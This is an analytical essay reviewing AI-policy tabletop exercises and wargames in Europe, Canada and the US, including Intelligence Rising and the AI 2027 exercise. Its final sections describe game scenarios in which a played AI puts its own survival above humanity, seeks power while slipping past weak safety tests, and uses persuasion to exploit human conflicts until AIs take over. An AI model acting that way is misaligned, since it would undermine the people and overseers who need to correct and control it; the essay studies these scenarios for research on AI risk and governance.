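*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise in each country. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The organisers drew on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks. In each session, fifteen to twenty senior officials played members of the Cabinet. The results are therefore better evidence about governments than those of Robot Insurgency, where most participants were analysts.

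In turn 1, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model among the most capable of its day, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded its developer. In turn 2, a competing open-weight model appears that is just as capable and has few safety constraints. Anyone can download it and run it on their own computers, where its developer cannot monitor their use or cut them off. This inject removes the influence the Cabinet had in turn 1, because even a government that handled FlowGPT's developer perfectly now faces the same attacks from a model that nobody can recall.

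RAND's summary combines the findings from all three sessions, so readers can't tell whether, say, French officials protected the national developer more than Dutch officials did. This is a pity, because easy comparison between groups is one of the format's strengths.

The officials first argued about whether they were in a crisis. Criminals attack computer networks every day, and the participants had no agreed threshold for when faster and more numerous attacks became a national emergency. They spent time debating this when they could have been responding, and afterwards wanted governments to set thresholds in advance. The American groups in Robot Insurgency argued about attribution instead. The difference probably comes from the scenarios, since the European one named criminals as the culprits but left the seriousness of the attacks open.

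A threshold helps a government only if it can measure what is happening. The officials' agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so the players could not decide which systems to protect first. Their proposals included restricting access to the model and simulating attacks on critical systems to find weak points. They judged that giving specific, practical advice to the people and organisations most at risk was more useful than issuing a broad public warning or saying nothing.

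Public money gave the Cabinet some influence over FlowGPT's developer, but also a reason not to use it. Acting against the company meant admitting that the government had failed to supervise a project it had promoted, and accepting the political and economic damage of turning on a strategic asset.

The players also had no reliable way to assess the model themselves, so they depended on the developer's risk assessment, which was voluntary and might be biased. They wanted independent technical staff who could evaluate such models, and regular information from developers, which the government could obtain by attaching conditions to public funding and procurement. The call for independent evaluators warrants some caution because one of the organisers is an institute that does this work. However, the American players in Two Moonshots also wanted their government to be able to check a company's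 claims.

### When the developer is out of reach

Together, the two turns cover a developer that the government funds and a model that no one can withdraw. They leave out a third case, which may be the most likely for these countries, in which a foreign company runs the model on its own servers and could restrict it within hours, but the playing government cannot order it to. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a report for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, concludes that Europe has limited leverage in the AI supply chain and that its governments' awareness of developments at the frontier is uneven.

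A real case came up in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute was the only government organisation outside the United States given access to the model for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement. The governments of Germany, the Netherlands and France had to rely on what the British, the Americans or Anthropic chose to tell them.

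Technical capacity alone would not have changed this. France already had an AI safety institute, and CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* records that it was a founding member of the international network of such institutes in 2024, but it didn't get Mythos. Germany has since set up an institute too. In the newsletter post *Getting frontier access*, Grimm argues that Europe's new institutes should negotiate with American companies for access to their best systems. That seems right but incomplete. The FlowGPT players asked for people who could evaluate a model, and a government in the third case would also need an agreement, made before the crisis, that the company will give those people access.

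Without such an agreement, the Cabinet would probably have to ask Washington to intervene. Coordination between the United States and Europe on AI and national security was already limited under President Biden, according to CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), and the second Trump administration's early decisions put the two sides further apart. Washington has also needed European help. The same paper describes how the United States pressed the Netherlands to stop exports to China of advanced lithography machines, which chipmakers use to print circuits, over the objections of their Dutch manufacturer, ASML. This gives the Dutch government some bargaining power, but withholding machines affects which chips exist in a few years and would do little about an attack already under way.

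European governments can help the victims of a cyberattack more easily than they can reach its source. In June 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency ran a two-day exercise in which more than 5,000 participants responded to simulated attacks on ports and railways. Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (2026) reports that the exercise was the first test of the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of emergency responders, and of the EU's updated plan for cyber crises. The reserve and the plan could help a FlowGPT Cabinet restore a port's systems in either turn, regardless of who had built the model.

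In the exercises, officials disagreed about how widely to share intelligence on the attacks, with options ranging from small groups of trusted allies to potential adversaries. The open-weight model makes wider sharing more attractive, since criminals can run it from any country, including those outside the trusted group. Participants also wanted international frameworks that could take effect quickly, because negotiations during the crisis were too slow. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight AI, likewise recommends cross-border intelligence exchanges and joint drills, but argues that each country must first be able to detect and classify incidents at home.

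The European priorities partly match those that Smith and colleagues report from Robot Insurgency, but the Europeans gave more weight to getting information from the developer. No one played the developer, so the exercises could show that officials would ask for this information, but not whether a company under pressure would provide it.

### Five futures in Ottawa

The Canadian event took place earlier, on 26 March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), an Ontario think tank, hosted it with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and Cabinet. They invited about 30 people to Ottawa for a full day, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Participants received a background paper beforehand, discussed the scenarios in small groups and then met in a closing plenary.

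*AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota's report on the workshop, builds its scenarios from three uncertainties about AI in 2030: which of five paths capabilities follow, from a stall to exponential growth; whether people can reliably control the systems; and whether there are many developers at the frontier, a few or just one. From the thirty possible combinations, the organisers chose five, mostly extreme ones, because governments tend to neglect those. They did not treat AGI as a separate stage because they expected it to lead almost at once to artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that vastly exceeds human ability at most or all cognitive tasks. They included futures in which people control an ASI, although they thought this very unlikely by 2030, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

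Two of the five futures came in variants, which made seven discussions:

| The world in 2030 | Some of the participants' concerns | Some of their proposals |
|---|---|---|
| AI has barely improved, but its use has spread | Crime that once required expertise; dependence on a few systems | More information-sharing between security services and companies |
| AI is close to human level, and AGI may be one breakthrough away | Loss of human expertise; AI agents colluding; middle powers caught between blocs | Adaptable laws; incident reporting modelled on aviation |
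| Several companies each control an ASI | Profit put before safety; governments nationalising the companies | Antitrust measures; powers to approve or ban software |
| Two rival states each control an ASI | An arms race; misjudgements about who is ahead | Careful export controls; information-sharing between the rivals |
| The United States has the only ASI | Pre-emptive nuclear strikes; a coup or struggle for control | Emergency plans; archives that are not digital |
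| China has the only ASI | World war; annexation of Taiwan; total surveillance | Pressure from allied countries for safe terms of use |
| Nobody can control the ASI | Human extinction; damage from the countermeasures themselves | Isolated networks; research on control; an agreement to prevent it |

The workshop was a strategic foresight exercise, not a crisis game. The report describes no roles, moves or adjudication. Participants discussed each future as themselves, and no umpire told them what their proposals had led to. There is also no sign that the workshop descended from the Cold War games. Cass-Beggs had previously led strategic foresight work at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and staff from Policy Horizons Canada, the government's foresight centre, led two of the Ottawa groups. The centre's *Foresight on AI* (2026) presents its own scenarios as aids to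 questioning assumptions and states that they are not predictions.

Because the organisers gave up play, they could set the scenarios almost five years ahead, well past Jones's two-year limit. A workshop also doesn't need an umpire to invent the moves of an uncontrollable superintelligence, because the organisers can state in the background paper that control has failed and ask what governments should have done earlier.

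Covering several futures also made it possible to check whether a policy that helps in one does harm in another. In the plenary, one participant remarked that the riskiest futures were those where the fewest actors controlled ASI, which suggests spreading control more widely. But in the report's account of the uncontrollable ASI, cautious companies lose a race to reckless ones, and more developers could make such a race harder to prevent. Players in a crisis game set in only one of these futures would probably have reached a sensible policy for it, but they might never have noticed that the policy could do harm in the other.

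Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort their recommendations in a similar way. Some, such as better defences against cyberattacks and a system for reporting AI incidents, would be useful in most futures, while others, such as the ability to stop anyone in the world from creating ASI, matter mainly in one. They suggest that governments may need to start on both now because the stakes are high and the warning may be short. Starting now is reasonable for emergency plans, which do little harm if nobody needs them. It works less well for AI adoption, which they would speed up if progress stalls and might limit by international agreement if AI comes close to human level.

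Clingendael's Dutch study *From foresight to execution* also uses several futures. It estimates how each of three "Plausible Tomorrows" would affect six Dutch national security interests, so a minister can see which interest is at risk in every future. The Ottawa report lists risks and proposals for each scenario but has no common scale for comparing the scenarios.

The workshop is much weaker evidence of what governments would do. Participants discussing a sole American ASI expected other powers to be tempted to strike before the gap became too large. They may be right, but nobody had to play a leadership considering such a strike. According to Crisis Response Journal's *Can wargaming help*, wargames are valuable because they show how different people might behave under stress, and the Ottawa participants were not under stress.

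The discussion of a sole Chinese ASI would have benefited most from an opposing team. Some participants called this future the worst thing that could happen, and the group identified no benefits. Several assumed that an American ASI would be less dangerous to Canada because the two countries are allies. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed that relationship, some answered that Canada should hope to be on Washington's good side. A team playing the White House could have set conditions for its goodwill, and the Canadians would have had to decide whether to accept them.

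The report's main conclusion is that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including AGI or ASI within five years. In the Canadian debate, the Network for Strategic Analysis' *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* has since cited this conclusion as a finding of the exercise. But the day's discussion in Ottawa gives it little independent support, because the organisers chose mostly extreme scenarios and described them in the paper that participants read beforehand. Cass-Beggs and da Mota support the conclusion mainly with an argument that does not depend on the exercise. They argue that even a five per cent chance of AGI or ASI within five years would justify having plans, because the consequences could be so large.

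## Intelligence Rising: companies as playing teams

In the European exercises, officials wanted AI developers to tell them more about their models, but nobody played a developer who could refuse. Intelligence Rising gives that role to two of its four usual teams, which play technology companies. The other two play the governments of the United States and China. The four teams spend about a simulated decade competing over very advanced AI. Researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University designed the game, and three of them later reported on 43 sessions they had run.

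### From free role-play to written rules

Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), conceived the game after visiting Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017. There he took part in a three-person role-play about AI that, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, "did not end well". He and his colleagues then ran their own versions. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants.

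Most of these early games had almost no rules. Players usually chose their own roles, from heads of government to campaigners, and could try anything they thought of. A facilitator acted as Jones's control group had, sometimes with the help of a random number. Players had to be realistic without being too cautious. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something they thought had only a 10 per cent chance of happening. One game, with players as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent and press reports that somebody had developed AGI. The newspapers' sources were between 25 and 75 per cent confident that it was safe. After each game, the facilitator revealed what had stayed secret, and the players discussed what had surprised them and which rulings they disputed.

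The games allowed so much freedom that the designers found it hard to see patterns across them. They wrote a more structured version with eight roles: the president and defence minister of each country, and the chief executive and head of AI research at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and at its Chinese counterpart Tencent. This became a full tabletop game through two design workshops in Oxford, in 2019 and early 2020. During the pandemic the designers moved it online, simplified the technology rules and added formal conditions for winning and losing. When they returned to playing in person in 2022, they kept the online materials.

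The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay has overseen the game since 2022. CSER lists five versions, including a board game and a free-form role-play for large groups. In March 2025, Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* gave OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek as examples of company teams.

CSER says Intelligence Rising grew out of the "serious games" that organisations use for planning, which came from military practice. Avin and colleagues trace that practice back to Prussia in the late eighteenth century, and cite a 1997 RAND report on cybersecurity research as an example of how wargaming has spread to new subjects. They chose role-play partly because of research in which people who acted out a conflict together predicted the real decisions better than experts who thought about it alone. That research supports letting players interact, but it is little evidence that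 these games are accurate, because nobody can yet compare them with what really happened.

The later study of 43 games has a longer list of sources, which appears in full in its preprint, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024). The list includes a dissertation on policy games from RAND's graduate school. The preprint credits Herman Kahn for his work on scenario planning, though he had also advised the players in RAND's fourth political game, and it cites Thomas Schelling only on climate change. Neither this list nor the one in the 2020 paper includes Goldhamer and Speier, Bloomfield or Jones. The sources therefore document Intelligence Rising's descent from wargaming in general, but not from the free-form crisis game, which it resembles in its simultaneous moves, umpire and closing discussion.

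### How a round works

This section describes the rules of the online version, which changed little between 2020 and 2024. The description is based on the player slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, and the published study of the 43 games, *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025).

A typical game has 8 to 12 players in teams of two or three. Each round represents two years of game time and takes about half an hour. The planned length is four to six rounds according to the slides, while CSER says games often cover 10 to 14 years. A session lasts about four hours, including the introduction and debrief.

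Each team has scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget. It also has a supply of "AI talent", which stands for researchers, data and computing power.

Each round begins with negotiation, when teams can meet in private and bargain back and forth, which is much harder in Jones's format. Each team then chooses two policy actions in plain language, at least one of them public, without knowing what the others have chosen. These two actions cover two years of a superpower's policy, so the players have to decide which problems to neglect. Each team must also assign all its AI talent to projects, openly or in secret.

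The projects come from a technology tree, a chart showing which advances a team needs before it can attempt others. One branch covers language and models of the world, and the other covers systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Basic research unlocks further research, as well as products and capabilities that raise a team's scores. The tree also includes safety technologies. The fourth and highest level is radically transformative AI (RTAI), the designers' term for AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. RTAI can be either AGI, which here means a system that pursues goals of its own accord, or "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of specialised systems that together could do as much as AGI.

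New technologies also bring harmful side effects, called "concerns", which lower a shared global stability score unless players deal with them. Everyone loses if stability reaches zero or if a team develops RTAI without enough safety work. A team wins by developing RTAI safely, or by raising one of its scores three points above the next highest and keeping it there for a full round.

The facilitator settles most uncertain results by rolling several six-sided dice for an action, and a 5 or 6 is a success. Research projects get one die for each unit of talent. Dice also decide the American presidential election held every second round, with allowance for unrest or the state of the economy. Jones advised against random draws, but they spare the facilitator some of the blame for bad news. The facilitator still decides much else, including what an unusual action requires, whether a government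 can nationalise a company, how safe a finished system is likely to be, and when a company without a team makes a discovery.

As an example round with invented numbers, suppose that Alphabet has five units of talent and that any project or action needs one success. In negotiation, Alphabet assures the US government that it puts safety first. Its public action is to found a safety institute, and its secret action is to recruit researchers from Tencent. It assigns one unit of talent to safety and four to a general language model, a sample card in the slides that brings an extra unit of talent. The four dice for the language model give a 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80 per cent, chance of at least one success.

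China, meanwhile, secretly uses three points of cyber power to try to steal the research. At one die per point, it has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding. If the rolls are independent, there is a 56 per cent chance that Alphabet builds the model and China steals it in the same round. If both succeed, the facilitator announces the breakthrough to everyone but tells only the Chinese team about the theft, so Alphabet plans its next round as if it were still ahead.

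### A treaty and its collapse

The facilitator and players of one online game later published accounts of it. Five people played the United States, China, Tencent and Alphabet. The player running China had played before. He expected the others to care about AI safety and want a happy ending, so he decided to appear cooperative while secretly building up cyber power.

The American team spent six years of game time negotiating an agreement to share safety research and stop most work on capabilities. The United States would police Alphabet, and China would police Tencent. The treaty had no arbiter. Companies without a team had not signed it and carried on with their research, and the facilitator decided how much progress they made. The treaty also lacked a clause requiring China to stop hacking, which the Americans thought it included. The Chinese player had left the clause out when he copied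 an earlier draft, and his opponents signed in a hurry without noticing.

Later, China came close to winning on cyber power. The Americans privately told Alphabet that they would ignore the treaty if the company researched cyber weapons. Alphabet's player took this as an opportunity to try to build AGI, reasoning that if anyone was going to build it, it should be his company, which had done the most safety research. He meant to do the work in secret, but he didn't understand how secret actions worked and announced it to everyone.

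China responded with military and cyber attacks on Alphabet. The United States offered to join a Chinese-led coalition but lost the dice roll, and then used strategic nuclear weapons. Alphabet attempted AGI with its one remaining unit of talent and failed. China won through its cyber power, spent years checking the safety of its own AI services, and deployed them successfully.

Having a separate company team made a large difference. A single team playing both the United States and Alphabet could have broken the treaty, but its government could not have authorised one violation and been surprised by another. The players were also responsible for the missing clause, since no rule required it.

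However, the rules had created the American team's dilemma. The team would lose if China kept a three-point lead for one round, but no real government faces defeat by such a fixed margin. One American player admitted afterwards that he should have preferred a Chinese victory to a disaster for everyone, and wished the game had let all the teams win together.

### What the facilitators report from 43 games

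Gruetzemacher and colleagues cover games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in all. Avin helped run 20 of them, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15, with some overlap. The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, led the review and had not facilitated any games. The facilitators had written up 17 of the games on a standard form, and for about a quarter of the games they also wrote a report for the client. Each facilitator reread these notes and made a separate list of lessons. The three then grouped the items and discussed them. Most of the findings are therefore worded as "often" or "in most games" and rest on what three people remembered and agreed on.

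Races were among the most common events. When companies did their research in public, they almost always raced each other. In most games, governments also competed by funding companies or buying their services. Direct races between states, which usually required nationalisation, occurred in what the facilitators call a large minority of games. Several teams often reached RTAI on the final turn. Each needed its own safety roll, and a single failure meant a bad outcome for everyone. If two systems each had a 70 per cent chance of being safe, both would be safe only 49 per cent of the time.

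Company teams spent much of their time persuading governments, including the rival government, that AI safety mattered. As RTAI came closer, they tended to put most of their talent into capabilities, and either left safety to the end or tried to get governments to share the cost. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy RTAI the chance to wait because of safety concerns. According to the study, no team accepted, although many players had been worried about AI safety before they arrived.

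Timing partly explains why players did not stop when they were one roll from winning, which is one of the study's most striking results. On the last turn, a team that waits gives up its chance to win and gains nothing. In the published playthrough, which was probably one of the 43 games, China did spend years on safety checks, but only after it had beaten everyone else, and the facilitators may not have counted this as a delay. They also report that players sometimes paused earlier, before anyone had reached RTAI, and that this often prevented a catastrophe.

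Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop RTAI jointly. When one did, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply. Cheating was easier if the parties had put little effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial AI resources cheated, but this can happen even if most players are honest. If each of four parties independently keeps its word 80 per cent of the time, at least one will cheat in 59 per cent of games. Better evidence that the agreements were fragile is that teams often negotiated them at the end, under time pressure, after spending years of game time deceiving one another.

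Theft of research secrets, including model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), was one of the most common events. Late in a game, one bloc often led in research and the other in cyber power, so a single theft could wipe out the research lead. Thefts sometimes succeeded even when companies and governments pooled their defences. The facilitators thought building up cyber power could be more destabilising than building up armed force, possibly because teams could hide cyber power and felt less inhibited about using it.

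In quite a few games, the bloc in second place used cyber operations or military force to stop the leader from completing RTAI, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. In around a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan to seize its chip factories. The invasions slowed the American companies but rarely decided the game. Military conflict never improved the ending, because it destroyed data centres and safety research and gave the survivors a reason to hurry.

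These players seem less restrained than those in the Cold War games, although the study gives no count of nuclear attacks, so the rates can't be compared. One likely reason is that they expected to lose more by holding back. The POLEX II teams could avoid a confrontation for three moves and still have most of their choices open, whereas a government in Intelligence Rising that lets its rival finish RTAI may never get another chance to act. The facilitators concluded that states would need to guarantee one another's independence before anyone built RTAI, because the losing state would otherwise see RTAI's deployment as a threat to its existence.

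Players acting for China and its technology company tended to sit at the same table and plan together, though nobody had told them to. American companies, by contrast, helped their government in exchange for favours, such as lighter regulation, and deceived it much more often. Elections added to the instability on the American side, particularly when a Republican succeeded a Democrat. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the race was very sensitive to changes of power in the United States.

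The players' backgrounds may explain much of these contrasts. Most players came from Europe or the United States and were less comfortable acting as Chinese leaders. Even Americans found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties. The designers noticed early on that players knew roughly what a US president wants, but many had little idea what the head of a technology company or AI laboratory does. Later groups knew more about AI, and in at least ten games over half the players worked in AI development or governance. But only four of the 43 sessions were for AI companies, so much of the evidence about how these companies behave came from players who had never run one.

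Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems. The three facilitators also designed the game, wrote the study, came from similar backgrounds and exchanged lessons throughout, so their impressions were not independent. They ruled differently on matters such as nationalisation. Players tended to be young, educated and well off, and many belonged to groups already interested in AI risk. The game also gave teams only to large firms, although start-ups were producing much of the best AI. The researchers would like other groups to build their own games so that results can be compared.

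### How much the rules decide

Another difficulty is that the designers wrote some of the findings into the rules. RAND's Social Science Division had objected to the mathematicians' Cold War Game on similar grounds. The most important design choice in Intelligence Rising is the technology tree, in which steady investment leads to RTAI within about a decade, progress does not stall for long, and whoever gets there first may gain a decisive advantage. Much else in the game follows from these assumptions, including governments that cannot keep up and rivals that would rather attack than lose.

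Other rules have the same effect. Teams must assign all their talent every round, so they can stop advancing capabilities only by finding other projects for it, such as safety research. The designers also write that they built the game so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. They report that governments reacted too late in most games, which partly confirms that the rules worked as intended. For five of the findings, the table shows what the rules contributed and what the players added.

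| Finding | What the rules contribute | What the players added |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race | A team can win by completing RTAI | Players pursued ever more advanced technology even before the game had formal victory conditions |
| Governments fall behind | New technologies cause problems unless governments act early | Some government teams worked on misinformation while companies approached RTAI |
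| The United States struggles to nationalise companies | The facilitator requires extra checks for opposition in Congress or the courts | American companies bargained with their government and deceived it |
| Agreements break down | The facilitator may offer each party a secret chance to cheat | Teams took it, and had often negotiated too late |
| Teams deploy RTAI without waiting | The game is nearly over | Teams refused to wait even when the facilitator offered |

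The finding that nationalisation is harder in the United States than in China is the weakest of these, because the facilitators' own rules made it harder. They had reasonable legal and political grounds, and the rule may well be accurate, but the games cannot provide evidence for it. The finding about races is stronger, because a similar pattern appears in the 2020 paper, which describes games played before the designers had formalised the victory conditions. However, those games already had a technology tree and scarce talent, so the players were not starting from a neutral position.

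The designers have answered the criticism about speed twice. In 2020, Avin and colleagues admitted that the game assumed fairly rapid progress, which was "in no way certain". They chose this assumption because they could not run a realistic role-play in the politics of 2050 or 2100, role-play works best for large and uncertain changes, and a fast scenario is more engaging. They also argued that leaders would need to be ready if such changes did come within decades. They pointed out the assumption in every debrief and were exploring versions with less dramatic change.

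Five years later, Gruetzemacher and colleagues gave a stronger reply. They wrote that they had deliberately made progress in the game faster than their own median forecasts so that players would consider the possibility. To their "chagrin", the faster pace had turned out closer to reality than they had expected.

This is a good answer to anyone who dismissed the game in 2020 as too fast, because a slower game would have prepared its players worse for the years that followed. But the designers could compare only the lower levels of the tree with real events, roughly up to 2024. The findings about attacks and last-minute deployments depend on the top level, which assumes that one system can settle the contest between the great powers and that a roll of the dice determines whether the system is safe. Rapid progress in language models may support the pace of the early levels, but it is not evidence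 for either of these assumptions.

The game's two purposes, exploring plausible futures and raising awareness of catastrophic risks, are also in tension. To raise awareness, it makes sense for the designers to choose a fast and dangerous scenario and tell players afterwards that they did so. To explore plausible futures, they would need to vary the assumptions and see which findings hold. For example, they could run games in which the technology tree stops one level below RTAI. If the runner-up still attacked, fear of a rival's final breakthrough could not fully explain such attacks.

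They may already have material for another comparison. In 2023 they added a "Policy Tree", based on research on governing advanced AI, to some games, and they left those games out of the study. If governments with this help still fell behind the companies, a shortage of ideas among the players would be a less likely cause.

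## The AI Futures Project exercise: an AI system as a player

The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit that publishes forecasts about AI, runs an exercise in which one participant plays the AI from the start. The AI may have goals its makers never intended, and the people playing presidents and chief executives have to decide how far to trust it. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, nobody plays the AI systems. Teams build, steal and bargain over them, and a dice roll near the end determines whether a finished system is safe.

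The project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in 2025. In it, AI systems become more useful for AI research than the best human researchers, each generation helps build a stronger one, and superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. The story has two endings, one disastrous for humanity, and which one happens depends on the choices of groups such as the American and Chinese governments. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, previously worked on scenario planning at OpenAI.

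The exercise and the *AI 2027* scenario developed together. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, more than a dozen exercises with hundreds of people informed the scenario, and the project has now run over 30. The exercise begins partway through the scenario. A session that unfolds much like the scenario is only weak evidence for it, because the scenario already contains ideas from earlier players and hosts of local sessions ask new players to read it beforehand.

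Past participants include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The organisers don't say where they got the format, so only resemblance links it to the Cold War crisis game. They did have some contact with RAND's designers, as the reviewers they thank include a Matt Chessen, apparently the co-author of RAND's reports on Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift. But a reviewer's comments on a scenario aren't evidence that either group took its format from the other.

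### How a session runs

The organisers' version takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. It opens in April 2027, when an American AI company has just built a "superhuman coder". Inference Magazine's *AI 2027*, a review of the scenario, reports the scenario's definition of this as an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at such a company can do, but faster and more cheaply. China has stolen the system's weights and runs its own copy, and AI is speeding up research on both sides. The players therefore face the kind of dilemma Jones wanted, because a government that slows the American company for safety may let China overtake it.

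*A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, which Adler published in June 2025, is the fullest account from inside a session. Adler played the AI and was one of about a dozen people around a conference table. The players in the roles of the US President and the President's chief of staff sat opposite him, and a man on his left played the entire AI safety community. Adler is not a detached observer, since the project thanks him for reviewing *AI 2027*.

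*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an announcement by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance for a local session of the project's game, describes more of the rules. Participants play the US government, a leading AI company, China, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. The company's leadership and safety team are separate roles, so a dispute between them can arise during play. All participants should act as their character realistically would, given what that character knows and wants.

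The facilitator, called "Reality", does most of what Jones's control group did. Reality plays the rest of the world, adjudicates contested actions, and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. But Jones divided that work among several umpires, who had three or four hours between moves. Reality has to rule while a dozen people wait for the next half-hour turn.

Local groups have changed the exercise's timing and roles. Parzival's *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)* announced a Munich session with roles such as Sam Altman, Xi Jinping, Elon Musk and *The New York Times*.

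| Version | Start in game time | Length of a turn | Game time per turn | AI roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' game, 2025 | April 2027 | 30 minutes | A few months | One AI system |
| Montréal session | January 2028 | About 30 minutes | 1 to 3 months | "The AIs themselves" |
| Munich session | May 2027 | About 10 minutes | 1 month | A future OpenAI model, and a decentralised network of AI agents |

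The Munich game covers about as much game time per hour as a game with half-hour turns of three months each. Its players can respond to events every month but have only ten minutes to decide what their government or company will do.

In Adler's session, AI abilities grew at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*, regardless of what the players did elsewhere. His character became more capable in each round, including at training even stronger AI. Each half-hour turn covers two months, so a game that starts in April 2027 would reach the end of that year, and superhuman AI, in about four turns. In that time, the President's player has to learn what the technology can do, negotiate with China and decide what to do about the company.

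The organisers' page does not explain the mechanics in detail, and people who wanted to play the game or help develop it have asked online for the rules. Players' comments on a later game partly explain the role of computing power, or compute. Compute limits how many copies of an AI can run at once, so a company's share of the world's compute is roughly its share of the AI workforce. In that game, the AIs in OpenAI's data centres began as 20 per cent of the world's AI population and at one point were a little over half.

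### How the AI gets its goals

Adler first rolled dice to determine the values of the AI he was playing. Like the organisers, he believes nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want. The first powerful AIs might share human values, or they might be misaligned, meaning they pursue different values. Adler rolled an AI that was misaligned but not malicious. It would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if it had to choose between them.

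This roll comes before play, unlike the safety roll in Intelligence Rising, and a person then has to work out what the goals mean in each new situation. An AI with Adler's values might serve its company well as long as nobody threatened to shut it down or replace it. The danger it poses therefore depends partly on the other players, who may provoke a conflict without knowing that one was possible.

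In a later game, the AI player drew the AI's goals from a range that included aligned ones, misaligned ones and mixtures of the two. The AI badly wanted power but had ethical limits on how it would pursue it. The American companies did not discover this in their safety tests because they tested mainly for flagrant misconduct, which the AI's ethics ruled out anyway. One player concluded that there are no really good tests for power-seeking or persuasion today, since realistic test environments are so hard to build. That may be true, but the game is not evidence for it, because someone at the table had to decide what the imaginary tests would find.

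An AI controlled by a player can answer questions, make offers and change its plans when surprised, so the other players face the "antagonistic will" that Bloomfield had valued in games. The other modern exercises lack this. RAND kept its rogue agents silent, and the committee in Robot Insurgency could only speculate about their goals.

The AI is also an unusual opponent. Unlike Red and Blue, which sat in separate rooms, it works for its company and may advise governments, so the other players need its help to respond to a crisis that it may have caused. If the player acting as President refuses to consult it, they lose the best available advice, while a rival leader may keep using it.

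The dice make the games harder to compare because they assign the AGI's goals by chance. The organisers report that the AGI sometimes follows human intentions and is sometimes misaligned, but the proportion of misaligned AIs mostly reflects the odds they chose. The players' actions after the roll are more informative. According to the organisers, governments sometimes fail to act and leave power with the leading company. Cyberattacks happen in every game, an invasion of Taiwan in some, and a full world war in a few. The cyberattacks are unsurprising, since the game opens just after China has stolen an AI model. The organisers give no counts for the other outcomes, so readers can't tell whether Taiwan is invaded more often here than in Intelligence Rising.

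### Two games with opposite endings

A player who later took part in two of the project's games published reflections on both without revealing their role. The organisers had changed one government in each game. In the first, they made the American administration more competent, and more worried about AI catastrophe, than they expect a real one to be. That administration led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

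In the second game, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was this time the competent and worried one, and considered both human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The AI companies, the safety community and Europe acted as the players thought they would in reality, and the AIs won easily.

The player attributed the difference to what each government could do without a deal. If talks fail, the United States can carry on, probably win the race, and accept some risk that AI takes over. China's prospects without a deal are much worse, so it will accept almost any American offer that gives it a share of the future. In the first game, China could not persuade even an economic partner like Brazil to support its counterproposal to the American deal, because Brazil was afraid to oppose the United States. When China proposes a pause, as in the second game, it has little to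 offer a country that is ahead and does not fear an AI takeover. Even if China did more for safety than the United States and put all its resources into closing the gap in compute, it could still be in a difficult position.

Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, for instance by pressing for a deal much earlier. But the game started only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to gain bargaining power. A government that started several years earlier could build more data centres and win over allies before proposing a deal. The result is therefore better evidence about Chinese diplomacy that starts late than about Chinese diplomacy in general.

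The player's explanation, that American leadership made the difference, is plausible, but the two games don't establish it. Each kind of game was played only once, and differences in the players, the facilitator's rulings or the AI's goals could also have mattered. In the second game, the draw produced an AI that was very eager for power. To separate these causes, the organisers could replay "Optimal China" with a milder AI, or give the worried American administration the same power-seeking one.

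In the second game, the player was struck by how much influence the AI gained through persuasion when it was very good at it but not yet superhuman. The player also noticed that once AI reached a certain level, everyone who mattered strategically needed AI advisers, and the AIs made use of every conflict between humans. The player worried that persuasion could make even an obedient AI dangerous if people under its influence rewrote the rules it obeyed, but was not sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the games. A human who plays an AI persuades the others partly through personal skill, and the facilitator decides how well the AI persuades everyone outside the room.

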